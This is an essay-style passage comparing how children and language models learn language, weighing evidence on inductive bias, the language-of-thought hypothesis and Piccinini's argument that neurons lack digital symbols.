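People and language models resemble each other most in behaviour and least in learning, where the clearest difference is the amount of language they learn from. Griffiths and colleagues give estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for a human learner, against trillions of tokens for a language model. At 150 words a minute without a break, a listener would hear 100 million words in about 15 months and a trillion words in more than 12,000 years.

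When language models are trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, their command of language is "no longer as impressive", according to Griffiths and colleagues. Other groups have trained networks on video recorded from a child's or adult's point of view, on the theory that children learn from what they see as well as hear. Griffiths and colleagues report that none of these models yet has strong symbolic abilities.

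The difference matters because every set of examples fits many rules. Suppose someone learns that the string "1, 2 → 3" is allowed and has to guess what else is. One person might guess "3, 4 → 5", because the numbers count upwards. Another might guess "3, 4 → 3", because it uses the same characters as the example. A learner's tendency to prefer one guess to the other is its *inductive bias*. A learner whose biases suit the problem needs fewer examples to find the right rule. The large amount of text a model needs is therefore a sign that it starts with different biases from a child's, even if both learn good English.

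Training can change a network's biases. Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths gave a network practice on many small artificial languages, after which it learned new ones from few examples. The practice also made it somewhat better with deeply nested sentences when they trained it on English. Lake and Baroni used the same strategy for their language of coloured circles. Such practice could be a model of what evolution does for a child, who doesn't start from nothing either. But Goodale and Mascarenhas, drawing on work they took part in, mention that it may give a network a particular mechanism, such as a counter, rather than general expectations about language.

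Language models and children also learn from different material. Developers train language models on computer code, and some train them further with programs that check their reasoning. Children are taught symbolic systems at school, but they learn to talk without reading code. We don't know whether a network could gain the same abilities without code and these programs.

Piantadosi, whose rule-learning experiment Loo and colleagues reused, has argued that modern language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, because they acquire grammar from text without any built-in principles of grammar. He regards them as the best theories of language we have. Linguists have given three main replies. The best is that models and people learn from different data, which is also a problem for Hinton's argument against Chomsky. Chomsky objected that such models learn languages no human could learn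 as easily as ordinary ones, which would mean that they can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small GPT-2 models, which had more trouble learning artificial "impossible" languages than English, so the objection is at least too strong. Others point out that researchers need concepts from linguistics, such as subjects, clauses and agreement, to describe what a model has learned. They do, but Piantadosi is disputing the claim that grammar is innate, and a concept can be useful for describing a system without being innate in it.

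### Cups and logical operators

People's internal representations are much harder to compare with a language model's, because researchers can edit a model's vectors but not a person's thoughts. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's vectors became more closely aligned with human brain activity after its extra training. The brain scans they used measure the average activity of many thousands of neurons. Such scans can show that two systems treat similar situations similarly, but not whether a thought has parts.

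Most of the evidence on this point is therefore indirect. In 2023 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum published a long defence of Fodor's idea, calling the language of thought "the best game in town" where Fodor had called it the only one. They allow that the mind may use other formats too, including ones like those of neural networks. But they argue that many kinds of thought, in infants and animals as well as adults, share a cluster of six properties, which Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, lists and criticises:

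- *Discrete constituents*: a thought has separate parts, so that one can change while the others stay the same.
- *Role-filler independence*: a part keeps its meaning in different roles, as Ann does in "Ann sees Bill" and "Bill sees Ann".
- *Predicate-argument structure*: some parts apply to others, as "is red" applies to "the cup".
- *Logical operators*: there are parts that work like "not", "or" and "if".
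- *Inferential promiscuity*: thoughts of this kind can enter into many different inferences.
- *Abstract content*: they can be about things like "a container" in general, not just how a particular one looks.

In one of the experiments they rely on, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, A or B, behind a screen so that the participant can't see which. The experimenter then shows that A is empty. People, and some other animals, choose B without looking inside it first. They seem to reason that the reward is in A or B and isn't in A, so it is in B, which would take something like the logical operators OR and NOT.

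Piccinini objects that a fairly simple neural network can do the equivalent of this inference without containing any symbol for "or" or "not". An animal could also end up at the right cup merely by avoiding cups it has seen to be empty, because only one is left. He argues that even all six properties together fall short of a language, which must at least combine something like subjects and predicates into sentences, and sentences into longer ones. Maps and pictures can have separate parts and be used in inferences, and artificial networks can represent abstract categories.

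Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' evidence also includes the studies of made-up words like "wudsy", in which people seem to learn combinations of *and*, *or* and *not* as units. Loo and colleagues' results weaken that evidence, because a language model with no built-in logical operators fits people's answers better than the symbolic models do. However, the language model may have acquired operators of its own in training.

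Piccinini makes a similar criticism of work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who hold that humans have several inner languages that resemble programming languages. People remember regular sequences, such as ABAB or the corners of a square in order, better than irregular ones, as if they stored a short recipe instead of every item. Monkeys seem to lack this ability or acquire it more slowly, and young children and adults without Western-style schooling fall in between. The recipe could be a program, but Piccinini points out that it could also be an ordinary neural code that takes advantage of repetition and symmetry.

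### Spikes are not digits

Piccinini bases his own argument on neurons. He thinks Fodor's version of the language of thought requires *digital* symbols, and that brains don't have them. A digit is a state of one of a limited number of types, like the 0s and 1s on a Turing machine's tape. A system can reliably tell the types apart and put digits in a definite order to form a string.

Neurons resemble binary digits in that they either fire or don't, which McCulloch and Pitts relied on, but a string also needs a position for every digit. Computers get these positions from a clock that divides time into equal steps, so that a step with no signal counts as a 0. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such clock. Neurons communicate mainly by how often and exactly when they fire, and both can vary by any amount. In the 1990s some researchers looked for repeating groups of three or four firings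 that might act as code words, but those they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard answer to arguments from the brain was that neurons only implement thought. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but at a higher level of description the chip works with 0s and 1s. Piccinini replies that a chip does so only because engineers worked hard to place its parts precisely, keep them in step and make the system ignore everything between the two permitted states. He finds no sign of comparable machinery in the brain, where even the patterns formed by large groups of neurons seem to vary continuously.

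Piccinini accepts a limited language of thought. People understand sentences, many report an inner voice, and thoughts that involve tense or the difference between "I" and "you" seem to need the grammar of a natural language. Some of the brain's representations must therefore be language-like. But he thinks the brain stores them in graded codes and processes them as it does its other representations, using many features at once and not only their grammatical form. This *nonclassical* language of thought covers much less of the mind than Fodor's did.

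How much this undermines the classical theory depends on what the theory requires. Piccinini says it requires digital symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions, that thoughts have meaningful parts and that mental operations depend on structure, and a graded code could meet both. The vectors of GPT-OSS are graded, yet McCoy and colleagues could swap one part of a sentence for another inside them. So Piccinini has a strong case against the brain literally working like a digital computer. His claim that mental operations also respond to many things besides structure conflicts more directly with the 1988 theory, but he calls it a sketch of a hypothesis and concedes that nobody knows precisely how the brain processes language.

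If he is right, brains and language models have something in common, since he counts both as nonclassical. But the resemblance is loose, because analogue radios use graded signals too, just as transformers and brains do. He also says that language models compress statistical patterns without explicitly encoding the grammar of sentences, which seems too strong given the editing experiments on GPT-OSS.

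### Do the old signs still point to symbols?

Griffiths and colleagues start instead with the evidence for symbols in the mind. Classical theorists inferred symbols from people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn from a few examples. For decades these abilities were good evidence because only symbolic systems had them.

Neural networks now have, to a degree, the abilities that were taken as evidence that people think in symbols. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Language models also pick up new tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities can no longer show that people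 think in symbols. Showing this would require either new evidence or a demonstration that the networks get their abilities by implementing symbols.

They don't think this makes symbols irrelevant. The successful networks all learned from material that symbolic systems produced, such as sentences, code and mathematics, so logic and grammar still explain, at Marr's computational level, why the answers come out as they do. In the same way, aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing even though the bird doesn't do aerodynamics. If people's answers are only approximately logical, a network that approximates logic might describe them better than logic does. For example, both people and language models are more likely to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable.

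Goodale and Mascarenhas criticize this general line of thought, though they address Lake and Baroni's experiments, not Griffiths and colleagues' article. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they object that a network's systematic behavior need not explain why human minds have no gaps. They also reject the use of human lapses to excuse those of networks. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill might respond oddly to sentences about him, but this doesn't mean that their grasp of English has a gap.

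This reply defends the argument from systematicity better than it defends the others. Griffiths and colleagues are right that producing new sentences no longer shows that a mind uses symbols. The dispute over systematicity depends on whether human minds are as free of gaps as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Griffiths and colleagues cite critics who doubt that they are, while Goodale and Mascarenhas treat systematicity as a basic fact about thought.

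The old signs could still count as evidence of symbols, because networks may show them only when they have come to work with something like symbols. McCoy and colleagues found parts and roles inside language models, and Yang and colleagues found attention heads that treat words as variables. If networks with symbol-like structure show the signs and networks without it do not, then the signs are evidence of that structure wherever they occur, including in people. Li and Webb's small networks complicate this, since some gave right answers without any variables, though these failed a harder test.

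The other way concerns the amount of data. Griffiths and colleagues show that a network can acquire these abilities, but so far networks have done so only with far more text than a child hears, or with special practice chosen by their designers. A child who acquires them from 10 million words may still need symbols, or something that does the same job, from the start. The failure of networks trained on a child's amount of text is some evidence for this. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that they failed because they lacked symbols, rather than because they had no body, no family and nothing to talk about.
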